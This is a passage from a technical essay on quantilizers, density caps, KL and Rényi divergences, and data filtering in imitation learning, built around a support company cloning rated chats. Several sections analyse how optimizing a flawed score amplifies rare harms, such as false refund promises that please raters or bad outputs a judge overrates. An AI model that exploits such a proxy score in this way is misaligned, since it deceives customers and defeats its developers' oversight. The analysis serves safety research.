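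Beirami and colleagues compare the rules by win rate, the chance that a selected output outscores a fresh one from the base, with a tie counting as half a win. A threshold rule that keeps the top tenth of outputs has a win rate of 95 percent, while best-of-26 reaches 96.3 percent at about the same KL divergence. In their three-output example, the best-of-n policies and the optimal ones could differ greatly, but their win rates at equal KL divergence were nearly the same, and both beat the threshold rule. However, the threshold rule needs an average of only ten draws to produce an output from the top tenth, while best-of-26 always needs 26.

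Population geneticists seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Crow and Kimura (1979), in *Efficiency of truncation selection*, call truncation, which keeps everything above a cutoff, the most efficient form of directional selection. The two conclusions are compatible if they assume different limits. A breeder who must keep a fixed share of the herd can give each survivor only limited weight, much like a cap on the density ratio, and a hard cutoff is optimal under such a cap. Exponential weighting is better only if the limit is on KL divergence. A developer who cares more about how common any single behavior can become should prefer the cutoff, even though it gains less per bit of KL divergence.

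### Other measures of distance

KL divergence is one of several ways to measure how far a policy has moved. Mroueh derives upper bounds on other divergences for best-of-n, again by working with ranks instead of scores. The table gives four of his bounds at n = 10, along with the exact values for the top-tenth filter.

| Divergence | Bound for best-of-n | At n = 10 | Keeping the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
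| KL(new ‖ base) | log n − (n−1)/n | 1.40 nats | 2.30 nats |
| KL(base ‖ new) | n − 1 − log n | 6.70 nats | infinite |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 4.26 | 9 |

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event. Keeping the top tenth of demonstrations can raise an event's probability from 0.1 to 1, a change of 0.9. The chi-squared divergence is the squared deviation of the density ratio from 1, averaged over the base distribution, so it penalizes large ratios heavily. KL(base ‖ new) measures what the new policy has stopped doing. It is infinite for any hard filter, which gives some of the demonstrators' behavior zero probability, and it grows almost in proportion to n for best-of-n. A developer who wants a clone to retain rarely needed skills should track this divergence, because the usual KL divergence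 can stay small while those skills disappear.

Mroueh also uses total variation to relate the measured gain to the true one. If the score is never off by more than ε, the two gains differ by at most 2ε times the total variation, or about 1.4ε for best-of-10. The selection rule determines the total variation but not ε, which is a property of the score and so isn't included in any count of bits.

### What bits leave out

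Bits measure how narrowly a rule selects from the base, not how capable the resulting policy is. Cloning every chat from 50 expert clerks uses zero bits and might please more customers than cloning the top 1 percent of chats from 50 beginners, which uses 6.64 bits. The number of bits also doesn't depend on what the score measures. Keeping the top tenth of the company's chats uses 3.32 bits whether the company ranks them by rating or by number of exclamation marks.

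For the same reason, bits don't measure harm. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe a toy model in which a base model nearly always gives a good output, but an automatic judge mistakenly scores a few rare bad outputs higher. Because the bad outputs are rare, the judge looks accurate on ordinary samples. Suppose the bad outputs have a total probability of one in 1,000 and the judge scores them 7β too high. Exponential weighting then raises their probability to 52 percent, using 4.2 bits. If the rare outputs had been brilliant, the same 4.2 bits would have greatly improved the model's output. Rules with equal bits can also differ in risk because their density ratios can be very different, as with the three rules near 3.3 bits in the first table.

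Each additional bit of optimization from sampling roughly doubles the number of samples needed. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing is therefore probably uncompetitive with training a larger model for longer. A commenter there replies that training a student model on the filtered data might avoid this problem, since the developer would need to do the extra sampling only once. A developer who filters recorded demonstrations has to discard data instead, and at 6.64 bits the company would have ten chats left to learn from.

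### A quantilizer as an optimizer with few bits of choice

One objection to quantilizers is that a quantilizer with fraction q scores about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output, give or take a constant number of bits. If so, the quantilizer may be no safer than that optimizer.

Fewer than 2^(k+1) strategies fit into k bits. If the base distribution is uniform over them, the best one makes up more than 1/2^(k+1) of the base, so a quantilizer with q = 1/2^(k+1) has to pick it or one that scores equally well. Conversely, in a long numbered list of random draws from the base, a strategy from the top fraction q will usually appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. Specifying its number takes log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant, so an optimizer that can only choose a number on the list can do about as well as the quantilizer.

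This claim holds up well for scores. With 3.32 bits, an optimizer can pick the best of ten random draws. If scores are normally distributed, it gains 1.54 standard deviations, compared with the quantilizer's 1.75. One more bit lets it pick the best of 20, which gains 1.87.

The claim about safety depends on where the optimizer's options come from. If it gets ten fresh draws from the clerks' behavior for each complaint, it can't make any behavior more than ten times as likely, which is also the quantilizer's cap. Suppose clerks make false promises in 2 percent of chats, and these always receive the best ratings. The optimizer then makes a false promise in 18 percent of chats, and the quantilizer in 20 percent. If the optimizer instead keeps one fixed list of ten draws, the average is still 18 percent, but now there is an 18 percent chance that the list contains a false promise, in which case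 the optimizer repeats it to every customer.

The comparison fails if the short list doesn't come from the base. For example, a list of ten strategies might include one that clerks use once in a billion conversations. If that strategy scores best, the optimizer uses it every time, although the choice took only 3.32 bits. The quantilizer uses it at most once in 100 million conversations. The first half of the argument excluded this case by assuming that every strategy on the list has a substantial share of the base. A quantilizer is therefore safer because it is tied to trusted behavior, and an optimizer that uses equally few bits without that tie lacks the same protection.

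### One threshold for tasks of unequal difficulty

The calculations so far assume that every attempt is at the same task. When tasks differ in difficulty, filtering them all with a single threshold also changes which tasks the data contain. Suppose half of the company's complaints are easy and half are hard, and that 18 percent of the easy chats and 2 percent of the hard ones reach the threshold. The filter keeps 100 chats, and 90 of them are easy.

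Of the 3.32 bits, 0.53 come from the change from a 50/50 mix to 90/10, and the other 2.79 come from selecting among ways of handling each kind of complaint. However, customers decide which complaints arrive, so the deployed clone faces the original mix again. Its KL divergence from the clerks is log₂(1/0.18), or 2.47 bits, on easy complaints and log₂(1/0.02), or 5.64 bits, on hard ones. The average over incoming complaints is 4.06 bits, more than the 3.32 bits implied by the keep fraction. The cap of ten also fails for hard complaints, where a behavior can become 50 times as likely, and the clone has only ten examples of how to handle them.

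Such differences in difficulty are common. In the robot experiments of *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, about 90 percent of attempts at reaching, sliding and lifting earned good scores, compared with 50 percent for picking and placing, so the researchers set a separate cutoff for each group. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) measured how often a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved each problem. The model almost always solved about 40 percent of the problems and almost never solved about 18 percent. If it solved the remaining problems half the time, a filter that kept every correct solution would raise the easiest group's share of the data from 40 to about 66 percent and remove almost all of the hardest group.

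Developers have tried two ways to keep hard tasks in the data, which differ in how strongly they select. *DeNovoSWE* (2026), which trains agents to write whole software repositories, found that a fixed threshold would disproportionately discard attempts at harder tasks, so it lowers the threshold as difficulty rises. This keeps selection more even across tasks but accepts weaker work on the hard ones. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps the standard of correctness and samples harder problems more often, for example with 2, 10 and then 100 attempts per problem in successive rounds. A solution that the model finds once in 100 attempts has then gone through 6.64 bits of selection, compared with none for a solution it finds every time.

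## What limits on behavior survive the filter?

A model that perfectly clones all 1,000 chats does each thing about as often as the clerks do. Once the company selects chats by rating, this no longer holds, and a developer can hope for at most one of three weaker limits.

- A support constraint allows only behavior that has a nonzero probability under the base distribution. If no clerk would ever threaten a customer, the policy won't either.
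- A density constraint caps the density ratio. With a cap of 1/q, nothing becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the clerks.
- A limit on KL divergence restricts the average log of the density ratio, but not the ratio for any particular behavior.

The density constraint is the strictest. Capping the density ratio at 1/q keeps the KL divergence at or below log(1/q), because the KL divergence is an average of the log density ratio and an average can't exceed its largest term. A density cap and a KL limit both imply the support constraint, since any behavior with zero base probability would make the density ratio infinite. The reverse implications don't hold, and the differences between the constraints are very large for rare harms.

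### A density cap also caps hidden cost

Write h(x) for the hidden cost of a trajectory x, and suppose that h is never negative. If no density ratio exceeds 1/q, then new(x) ≤ base(x)/q for every x, and so

Σ new(x) · h(x) ≤ Σ [ base(x)/q ] · h(x) = (1/q) · Σ base(x) · h(x)

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it was among the demonstrators. Taylor derived this limit for quantilizers. If a false promise of a refund costs the company $50 and clerks make one in 2 percent of chats, the average cost is $1 per chat. A perfect clone of the top tenth costs at most an average of $10 per chat. If 12 of the 100 best chats contain a false promise, the clone costs an average of $6 per chat.

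Only the hidden cost's average among the demonstrators matters. The developer doesn't need to know what the cost is, which chats contain it or how bad the worst one could be. No weaker condition would give the same protection, because if a policy made some behavior more than 1/q times as likely, a hidden cost attached to that behavior alone would break the bound.

The multiplier reaches 1/q only if every chat with the problem passes the filter. A problem unrelated to the ratings, such as spelling mistakes, would stay about as common, and one that customers dislike would become rarer. False promises become more common because they please customers.

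The same proof covers weighted cloning, and the company can estimate the largest density ratio from the weights before training. Suppose its ratings are roughly normal, with a mean of 6, a standard deviation of 2 and a maximum of 10. Weighting by exp(score/β) with β = 2 then makes any chat at most about five times as likely, which gives a tighter bound than the top-tenth filter. The weighting loses this bound when β is very small or scores have no upper limit.

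### Carey's robust reward problem

The proof assumed that hidden effects can only be harmful, but clerks also do good that ratings miss. A clerk might spend ten minutes warning a customer about a dangerous appliance and get a low rating for it. A filter on ratings would remove such chats, and if their benefits had been offsetting the clerks' hidden harms, those harms would remain without the offset.

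Carey handles both directions in what he calls a robust reward problem. True performance is again U + I, the explicit reward plus the implicit reward. The designer knows only that I belongs to a set of possible implicit rewards, so Carey judges a strategy by its expected performance under the worst I in that set.

Without some restriction on I, every strategy could turn out arbitrarily badly. Carey requires the demonstrations to be k-adequate, meaning that the average of I over the demonstrators' actions is at least −k. The idea is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but must then demonstrate them properly. For his main result, he also assumes that no action has an implicit reward above some number c, so hidden effects are never beneficial when c is zero.

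His Theorem 5, which slightly extends a result of Taylor's, gives a quantilizer with fraction q this guarantee:

expected performance ≥ expected U − k/q − c · (1−q)/q

It follows from the cost bound. The quantity c − I is never negative and averages at most k + c among the demonstrators. Its average under the quantilizer is therefore at most (k + c)/q, and rearranging gives the last two terms.

Suppose a false promise does as much harm as a loss of 20 rating points. If false promises occur at a rate of 2 percent, k is 0.4. The table uses the same normally distributed ratings as before, without the scale's upper limit.

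| Keep fraction q | Average rating | Guarantee if c = 0 | Guarantee if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clone everything) | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 5.5 | −3.5 |

If the unmeasured effects of a chat can only be harmful, keeping about the top 30 percent of chats gives the company its best guarantee. If a chat can also do up to one rating point of unmeasured good, the best choice is closer to 70 percent, and keeping only the top 10 percent is much worse than not filtering at all. These are worst cases, so the real outcome may be far better.

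Carey's Theorem 6 shows that no other strategy can offer a better guarantee than a quantilizer. For any strategy that stays within the support, let 1/q be the density ratio of the action whose probability it raises most. Suppose that all the harm comes from this action and that every other action has the maximum implicit reward c. The harm can be chosen so that the demonstrators' average is exactly −k. The strategy then suffers the full loss that Theorem 5 allows for a quantilizer with fraction q. Its explicit reward can't be higher than that quantilizer's either, because the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any policy with the same density cap.

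For example, the policy from the first section that replays one particular chat 5 percent of the time makes that chat about 51 times as likely. With k = 0.4 and c = 0, this policy could lose 20.4 rating points if all the hidden loss were in that chat. The top-tenth filter could lose at most 4, even though its KL divergence is much larger.

Under the second part of Theorem 6, a strategy's performance has no lower bound if it gives any probability to an action that the demonstrators never take, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about that action. Carey points out that this affects common ways of combining imitation with optimization. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so an algorithm that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations has no guarantee.

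A quantilizer thus always has the best guarantee in this setting, with pure imitation as the case q = 1. The guarantee depends on c being finite. Carey shows that if unmeasured rewards have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. The guarantee also depends on k, which the company can't learn from ratings. Auditing a random sample of unfiltered chats would reveal a problem that occurs 2 percent of the time, but would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million chat that did 400,000 points of harm, even though that would also make k equal to 0.4.

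### What the support constraint allows

The action discussed earlier has a base probability of one in a million and outscores everything else by 20β, for example by 1 point at β = 0.05. Exponential weighting raises its probability to about 99.8 percent, while a filter that keeps the top 10 percent raises it to at most one in 100,000. Both policies satisfy the support constraint because the action's base probability is not zero.

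If the action does $1 million of hidden damage, its expected cost per use is $1 under the base, at most $10 under the filter, and about $998,000 under exponential weighting. Exponential weighting is also very sensitive to small changes in β. At β = 0.1, the policy takes the action only 2.2 percent of the time.

A support constraint protects only against behavior the demonstrators would never produce. Even this protection is hard to use when the base distribution is a language model, because language models assign some positive probability to practically every text, so a constraint that excludes only zero-probability behavior excludes almost nothing.

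### What a limit on KL divergence allows

KL divergence does register the change in the last example, which comes to 19.9 bits. It is much less sensitive when a policy gives a small amount of probability to something extremely rare. Compare two changes to a base distribution:

| Change | KL divergence | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the worst 20% of attempts | 0.32 bits | 1.25 |
| Move 1% of the probability onto an event with base probability 10⁻¹² | 0.32 bits | 10¹⁰ |

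In the first row, each remaining attempt becomes 1.25 times as likely, and the log of 1.25 is 0.32 bits. In the second, the log of the density ratio for the event is 33.2 bits, but the new policy produces the event only 1 percent of the time, so it adds just 0.33 bits to the average, and the slight fall in the probability of everything else brings the total down to 0.32. The first change can raise the average of any hidden harm that is never negative by at most a quarter, while the second multiplies that one event's contribution to the average by ten billion.

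A limit on KL divergence still restricts how common an event can become. If its probability rises from p to r, then

r · log(r/p) + (1−r) · log( (1−r)/(1−p) ) ≤ KL

This holds because sorting all behavior into two groups, the event and everything else, can't increase the KL divergence. A limit of 1 bit on that divergence allows an event with a base probability of 10⁻¹² to reach about 3 percent. Keeping the top half of attempts also uses 1 bit, but it can at most double the event's probability, to 2 × 10⁻¹².

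Keeping KL divergence small may be enough to limit ordinary harms. Mroueh proved his limit on the gain in average score for any quantity whose tails under the base are no heavier than a normal distribution's, so it also applies to a hidden harm with such tails. For example, if the hidden harm is longer chats, and chat length has a standard deviation of 3 minutes, a KL divergence of 0.32 bits can lengthen the average chat by at most 2 minutes. Rare catastrophes are different because nearly all of their expected harm comes from the extreme tail. The usual KL penalty in language model training is therefore better suited to limiting common annoyances than rare disasters.

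### Rényi divergence

KL divergence and the density cap are two members of one family, the Rényi divergences. Each has an order α, and for orders other than 1 the definition is

D_α(new ‖ base) = 1/(α−1) · log Σ new(x)^α · base(x)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence. At order 2, it is the log of the average density ratio under the new policy, whereas KL is the average of the log ratio, so large ratios have much more influence at order 2. As α grows without limit, the divergence approaches the log of the largest density ratio. Bounding the infinite-order divergence by log(1/q) is therefore the same as capping the density ratio at 1/q.

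The table compares three orders, in bits. The best-of-10 figures come from a formula that Mroueh derives as an upper bound for any order. The last column gives the highest expected cost per use that a policy could reach within 3.32 bits in the earlier example, where a one-in-a-million action does $1 million of damage.

| Order | Drop the worst 20% | Move 1% onto the 10⁻¹² event | Best-of-10 | Highest expected cost within 3.32 bits |
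|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2.02 | $203,000 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 26.6 | 2.40 | $3,000 |
| Infinite (density cap) | 0.32 | 33.2 | 3.32 | $10 |

A hard filter has the same Rényi divergence at every order, because everything it keeps has the same density ratio. Its KL divergence therefore also determines the maximum density ratio, which is not true of other rules.

The order determines how much a developer must assume about the hidden cost. At infinite order, the bound requires only the average cost under the base. At order 2, it requires the average of the squared cost, which is much larger for rare disasters. A bound based on KL divergence requires the average of an exponential function of the cost, and a single rare event with a very high cost can make this average so large that the bound is useless.

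The order also determines which selection rule is optimal. Suppose a developer wants the highest expected score within a fixed limit on the divergence of some order above 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best density ratio is zero below some cutoff score and above it is proportional to

(score − cutoff)^(1/(α−1))

At order 2 the exponent is 1, so the best rule is to weight attempts linearly by how far they exceed the cutoff. As the order rises, the exponent shrinks toward zero and the weights above the cutoff approach equality, which gives a quantilizer in the limit. As the order falls toward 1, the rule approaches exponential weighting.

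### Why offline reinforcement learning often prefers support constraints

Much of the research on learning from fixed records favors the support constraint, the weakest of the three limits, because of a problem with estimating value. Many reinforcement learners estimate an action's value, meaning the total reward that will follow from it, partly from their own estimates for the next step. They then choose the action with the highest estimate. If the records contain nothing like that action, the estimate may be far too high, and a learner that can't collect new data can't correct it.

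Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. In one experiment with a simulated one-legged robot, they trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, which only one of the agents had collected. The other performed much worse in every trial. A learner given a million steps of expert behavior soon started choosing actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value.

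They also proved that in a deterministic environment, a learner can evaluate a policy without extrapolation error if the policy takes only actions that were recorded in the same situation, even if each was recorded there only once. This explains why an action's frequency matters so little in this line of work. If an action appeared once and its result was good, a learner that relies on the reward can choose it often.

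The BCQ algorithm trains a generative model on the recorded actions, samples n candidates from it, adjusts each one slightly and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. It is close to behavior cloning with one candidate and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary value maximization with many candidates and unlimited adjustment. Without the adjustment, BCQ is best-of-n at each step, so it can't make any action more than n times as likely as the generative model does. The adjustment removes this cap because it can produce actions that the model would almost never generate. BCQ performed far better than its demonstrator, an expert whose actions were random 30 percent of the time and noisy otherwise.

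Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* for restricting a policy to the support, the set of actions it may take, but not restricting the probabilities within it. If the recorded behavior is close to random, a policy that has to match its distribution will also act almost randomly, even if the data contain enough information to learn a good policy. In their definition, the support contains only actions whose base probability in that situation is at least a threshold ε. Raising ε keeps the policy where its value estimates are reliable but may exclude the best actions. Their error bound has one term for each of these effects.

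Unlike a bare support constraint, the threshold also limits how much more likely an action can become. An action with a base probability of at least ε can become at most 1/ε times as likely, so with ε = 0.01 the cap is 100 for each choice. The practical algorithm, BEAR, doesn't enforce the threshold exactly. It compares small samples of actions from the policy and the data, using a measure that mostly reflects whether the two cover the same range. On a million steps from a partly trained policy, BEAR clearly outperformed BCQ. Replacing its measure with KL divergence gave worse results on such data, even after careful tuning. KL divergence did well in some cases, such as with data from an optimal policy.

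Uneven data strengthen the case for support constraints. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, give the example of human drivers, who nearly all stop at a red light but merge onto a highway in very different ways. A fixed penalty for deviating from the drivers' distribution of actions may be too weak at the light and too strong on the ramp. In a simulated maze, the recorded behavior was careful in narrow hallways and haphazard in wide rooms. Methods with a strong penalty wandered around the rooms, and with a weaker penalty they hit the walls in the hallways. The paper's method, ReDS, approximates a support constraint by relaxing the penalty where recorded behavior varies, and it reached the goal 80 percent of the time.

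They then tested ReDS on larger mazes with a simulated four-legged robot. On two datasets whose randomness varied from place to place, ReDS scored 73 and 53, compared with 55 and 42 for conservative Q-learning, the distribution-constrained method it builds on. On two datasets biased toward particular routes, ReDS scored 74 and 45, compared with conservative Q-learning's 73 and 50. BEAR scored zero on all four, so a support constraint doesn't guarantee good performance by itself. Each result averages only three training runs, and they used real evaluations to pick the best checkpoint for every method.

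In their tests on six standard datasets of simulated movement, plain cloning averaged 49 points, cloning the top tenth 82, conservative Q-learning 87 and ReDS 92. Outcome filtering achieved most of the available improvement, but the more flexible ReDS did better.

All of these scores measure the same reward that the methods were designed to maximize. The research assumes that the reward is right and that the learner may misjudge it where data are scarce. Hidden cost is a different problem, because a score can be wrong even about behavior that is common in the data. The company has 20 chats with false promises, which is enough for a learner to estimate their high ratings accurately. If it maximized ratings under a support constraint, it could still make a false promise in every chat, at a cost of $50 each.

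The same applies to the drivers. If the score counted only travel time, a support-constrained learner could take the fastest recorded merge every time, however dangerous it was. If one driver in 1,000 makes that merge, a density cap of ten would let the learner make it at most once in every 100 merges. The cap would also prevent the learner from always using an equally rare merge that was safe and efficient, even though support constraints are meant to recover that kind of performance.

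## Does it matter whether people, whole attempts or single steps are filtered?

The company could keep every chat from its best clerks, the best chats regardless of who handled them, or only the best individual replies from all the chats. In a task with 100 steps, keeping the better half of single steps can apply 100 times as much optimization as keeping the better half of people or whole attempts.

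| What the developer keeps | Most bits it can apply | Largest density ratio for a whole attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 people | 2.32 | 5 |
| The top half of attempts | 1 | 2 |
| All but the worst 1% of actions at each of 100 steps | 1.45 | 2.7 |
| All but the worst 10% of actions at each of 100 steps | 15.2 | 38,000 |
| The better half of actions at each of 100 steps | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

### Filtering people

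Suppose 100 people each recorded the same number of attempts, and the developer keeps only the attempts from 20 of those people. Each remaining person's share of the data rises from 1/100 to 1/20. No behavior can become more than five times as likely, so the KL divergence of the filtered data from the original data is at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

Keeping 20 of 100 people applies at most 2.32 bits of optimization, and often less, because the clone learns what people did, not who did it. If all 100 behave alike, removing 80 of them doesn't change the distribution of behavior, so the KL divergence is zero. If half use one style and half another, and the 20 who remain all share a style, that style goes from half of the data to all of it, which is 1 bit. The filter applies the full 2.32 bits only if the people it removes never do anything that the remaining people do.

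If each person recorded only one attempt, filtering by person and filtering by attempt keep the same records. With more attempts per person, each person's average result depends more on their habits and less on which customers they happened to get. But filtering by person cannot separate a clerk's good chats from their bad ones.

Whether the company filters clerks or chats affects which harmful behaviors the clone copies. Suppose each of the 20 false promises in the company's records added 4 points to the rating of its chat, and the company keeps its 10 best clerks out of 50. If one clerk made all 20 promises, one in every chat, that clerk's average is 4 points higher and the company almost certainly keeps them. The clone then makes false promises in 10 percent of its chats, because 20 of the 200 chats it learns from contain one. If 20 clerks made one false promise each, their averages rose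 by only 0.2 points, so the promises barely affect which clerks are kept and the rate stays near 2 percent. Keeping the 200 best chats instead would probably raise the rate to about 10 percent in both cases.

Filtering people also raises the average rating less than filtering chats does. Suppose chat ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the clerks' long-run averages have a standard deviation of only 1 point. The best fifth of chats then average 2.8 points above the mean, while the best fifth of clerks average about 1.4 points above it.

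### Why selection adds up over steps

Write aₜ for the action at step t and sₜ for the situation, which includes everything that has happened so far. Because the world responds in the same way under both policies, the density ratio of a whole attempt depends only on the actions:

new(x) / base(x) = Π new(aₜ | sₜ) / base(aₜ | sₜ)

Taking the logarithm and averaging over the new policy's attempts gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

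KL(new ‖ base) = Σ average of KL( new(· | sₜ) ‖ base(· | sₜ) )

Each term averages over the situations the new policy reaches at step t. If a filter keeps the better half of the actions in every situation, each remaining action becomes twice as likely. Every term is then log₂ 2, or 1 bit, so 100 steps add up to 100 bits. To stay within 1 bit over all 100 steps, the filter could drop only the worst 0.7 percent of actions in each situation.

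The total reaches 100 bits only if the filter's decision depends on the action itself. If it depends on later chance events, every action in a situation passes about equally often, and filtering doesn't change the clone's behavior. Steps where everyone takes the same action also add nothing to the total.

The chain rule also explains why filtering steps can improve performance so much. Suppose people choose badly at a tenth of their steps, independently each time. A flawless attempt at a 100-step task then has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, so a filter on whole attempts would need tens of thousands of records to find one. If a filter could recognize the bad tenth of actions in each situation, a clone trained on the remaining actions would be flawless every time, and it could be trained with far fewer records. The clone improves because attempts that were extremely rare become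 normal, which is what a density cap is supposed to prevent.

The more unusual actions a hidden harm takes, the more filtering single steps can raise its probability. Suppose a filter keeps the top tenth of actions in every situation. If one action is enough to cause the harm, that action becomes at most ten times as likely. If a fraud takes three actions, each with a probability of one in 100, its probability can rise from one in a million to one in 1,000. Keeping the top tenth of whole attempts could raise it only to one in 100,000.

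The outlook is better if hidden harms add up from step to step. The total then depends only on how often each situation and action occur together, and if none of these frequencies rises more than tenfold, neither does the total. But filtering single steps doesn't guarantee that limit, because it also changes which situations come up.

### Attempts that nobody made

Suppose half of the clerks let customers keep a faulty product but offer only a small voucher, while the other half ask for the product back and then give a full refund. Customers like keeping the product and getting a full refund. A filter that scores each reply separately would favor both replies, and the resulting clone would tell customers to keep the product and refund the full price, although no clerk has done this.

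Each of these replies is common among the clerks, so a model that ignores the first reply when choosing the second satisfies a support constraint at each step. But the whole attempt has zero probability among the clerks, so the model violates the support constraint on whole attempts, and its KL divergence from the clerks is infinite.

Some recombination occurs even without a filter. A plain clone without access to its first reply would combine the free product with the refund in a quarter of its chats. The filter raises that share to 100%, which is 2 bits of optimization relative to that clone. If a model uses the whole conversation as input, its training data contains no full refund after the words "keep the product," so it recombines only if it generalizes from other chats. Some generalization is unavoidable, because long conversations almost never repeat exactly and a filter can't compare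 actions in a situation that occurred only once.

Recombination is often what a developer wants. In a maze, one person may find a good route from the entrance to the middle, and another may find one from the middle to the exit. A robot that joins the two routes solves the maze even if no person solved all of it, and it loses nothing by ignoring how it reached the middle.

However, it weakens both parts of the safety case for imitation. The frequency argument is weaker because a recombined attempt may be something no person has done. The company also can't check for such attempts by reading the data it kept, because they don't appear there.

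The other argument for imitation was that nobody picked the system's actions for their measured consequences. Filtering people mostly keeps this true of individual actions, since a good clerk's bad replies stay in the data. A step filter selects each action based on an estimate of its consequences, so that estimate influences what the network learns much more directly.

### Experiments with people and attempts

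An early large-scale example is AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind presented in 2019. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained it to imitate recorded games by players above a minimum rating, then trained it further on games that higher-rated players had won. Selecting by rating filters people, because a rating summarizes many games, while selecting wins filters whole attempts. A decisive game has one winner and one loser, so keeping only the winner's side keeps half of the attempts, which adds 1 bit of selection to the filtering by rating.

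The most detailed comparison of demonstrators is also several years old. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people remotely operate a simulated robot arm, each recording 50 demonstrations per task. Two operators were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The table gives success rates for placing a square nut on a rod. Plain cloning uses only information from the current moment, while the version with memory also uses what happened earlier in the attempt.

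| Operators kept | Demonstrations | Most bits | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 300 | 0 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Experienced and adequate | 200 | 0.58 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Experienced and inexperienced | 200 | 0.58 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Experienced only | 100 | 1.58 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Inexperienced only | 100 | 1.58 | 22.0% | 39.3% |

Keeping only the two experienced operators' demonstrations improved plain cloning by 6 points but made the version with memory 12 points worse. The filter also removed two-thirds of the data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of quality. With equal amounts of data, training on the experienced operators' demonstrations worked much better than training on the inexperienced operators'. One plausible reason the methods differ is that a model with memory can identify the style an attempt began in and continue it, whereas plain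 cloning mixes the styles. Each figure averages the best checkpoints from three training runs, and choosing the best checkpoints makes all the rates somewhat optimistic.

In another of the study's datasets, a single operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one that put a can in the bin and one that threw it outside. Filtering by person could not separate these attempts, but filtering by attempt could remove every failure with 1 bit of selection. Without a filter, cloning with memory succeeded 70 percent of the time. Conservative Q-learning, which learned from the rewards, succeeded only 6 percent of the time. The six operators' recordings are still used as a benchmark, most recently in *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

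Newer work on whole attempts doesn't stop at removing failures. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, start with demonstrations that all succeeded and look for those that a robot can't imitate reliably. A person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, for example, but a robot that tries this may drop it. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

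1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task with several versions of that policy, saved at different points in training, and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict success from the robot's own position, and test it on attempts from a version it hasn't seen.
4. Drop the demonstrations whose average predicted success is below a threshold, and train again on the rest.

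In simulation, this raised success rates by 15 to 35 points compared with cloning everything. On the task of putting a square nut on a peg, the average success rate over six mixtures of demonstrations rose from 79.9 to 94.4 percent, while simply adding the robot's successful attempts to the training data gave 88.2 percent. The filter dropped 16 to 67 percent of the demonstrations for this task, depending on the mixture, which is only 0.25 to 1.6 bits of selection. On four tasks with a real robot, the gain averaged almost 30 points, with 30 trials per policy.

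These gains are large for so little selection, but the researchers had deliberately mixed different strategies. The simulated data came from scripts and, in the nut task, one skilled person, so the unreliable strategies were probably easier to separate than they would be in ordinary recordings. The filter also selects demonstrations by whether a clone succeeds when it tries the same thing, rather than by the demonstrator's own result. If success were measured by the customer's rating, Demo-SCORE would favor false promises that the clone could make convincingly.

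Chen and colleagues also tried dropping parts of demonstrations instead of whole ones. The average success rate was 93.4 percent, compared with 94.4 percent when whole demonstrations were dropped, so the finer filter brought no benefit. The classifier is given the robot's position but not the action it takes there, so the filter can remove parts in which the robot was in a risky position, but it doesn't select between actions in the same situation. The calculation that gave 100 bits therefore doesn't apply.

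### Experiments with single steps

Filters that compare actions need an estimate of each action's value, often written Q. An early example is the Q-filter, which Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) used in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* to teach a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. They trained the arm by reinforcement learning and added a cloning loss, which they applied only where the demonstrator's action had a higher estimated value than the policy's own. As the policy improves, fewer of the demonstrator's actions pass the filter, so imitation gradually stops.

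With rewards only for a finished stack, the full method stacked three blocks in 99 percent of attempts, compared with 1 percent for cloning. Most of this improvement didn't come from the filter. Removing the filter slowed learning on three-block stacks and had mixed effects on taller ones. The researchers had also rejected more than half of the stacking demonstrations by hand because the tower fell over, which is more than 1 bit of selection on attempts before any selection on steps. The policy also maximizes Q directly, so it isn't restricted to actions that people took.

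*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes a method much closer to the step filter in the table at the start of this section. For each recorded situation, the method samples 100 actions from a policy cloned from the data, estimates their values and finds the cutoff for the top fraction q. It keeps the recorded action only if its estimated value is above that cutoff, then clones the kept actions. In the ideal case, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely in any situation. The experiments used values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. At q = 0.1, the filter can apply up to 3.32 bits per step, or 332 bits over 100 steps.

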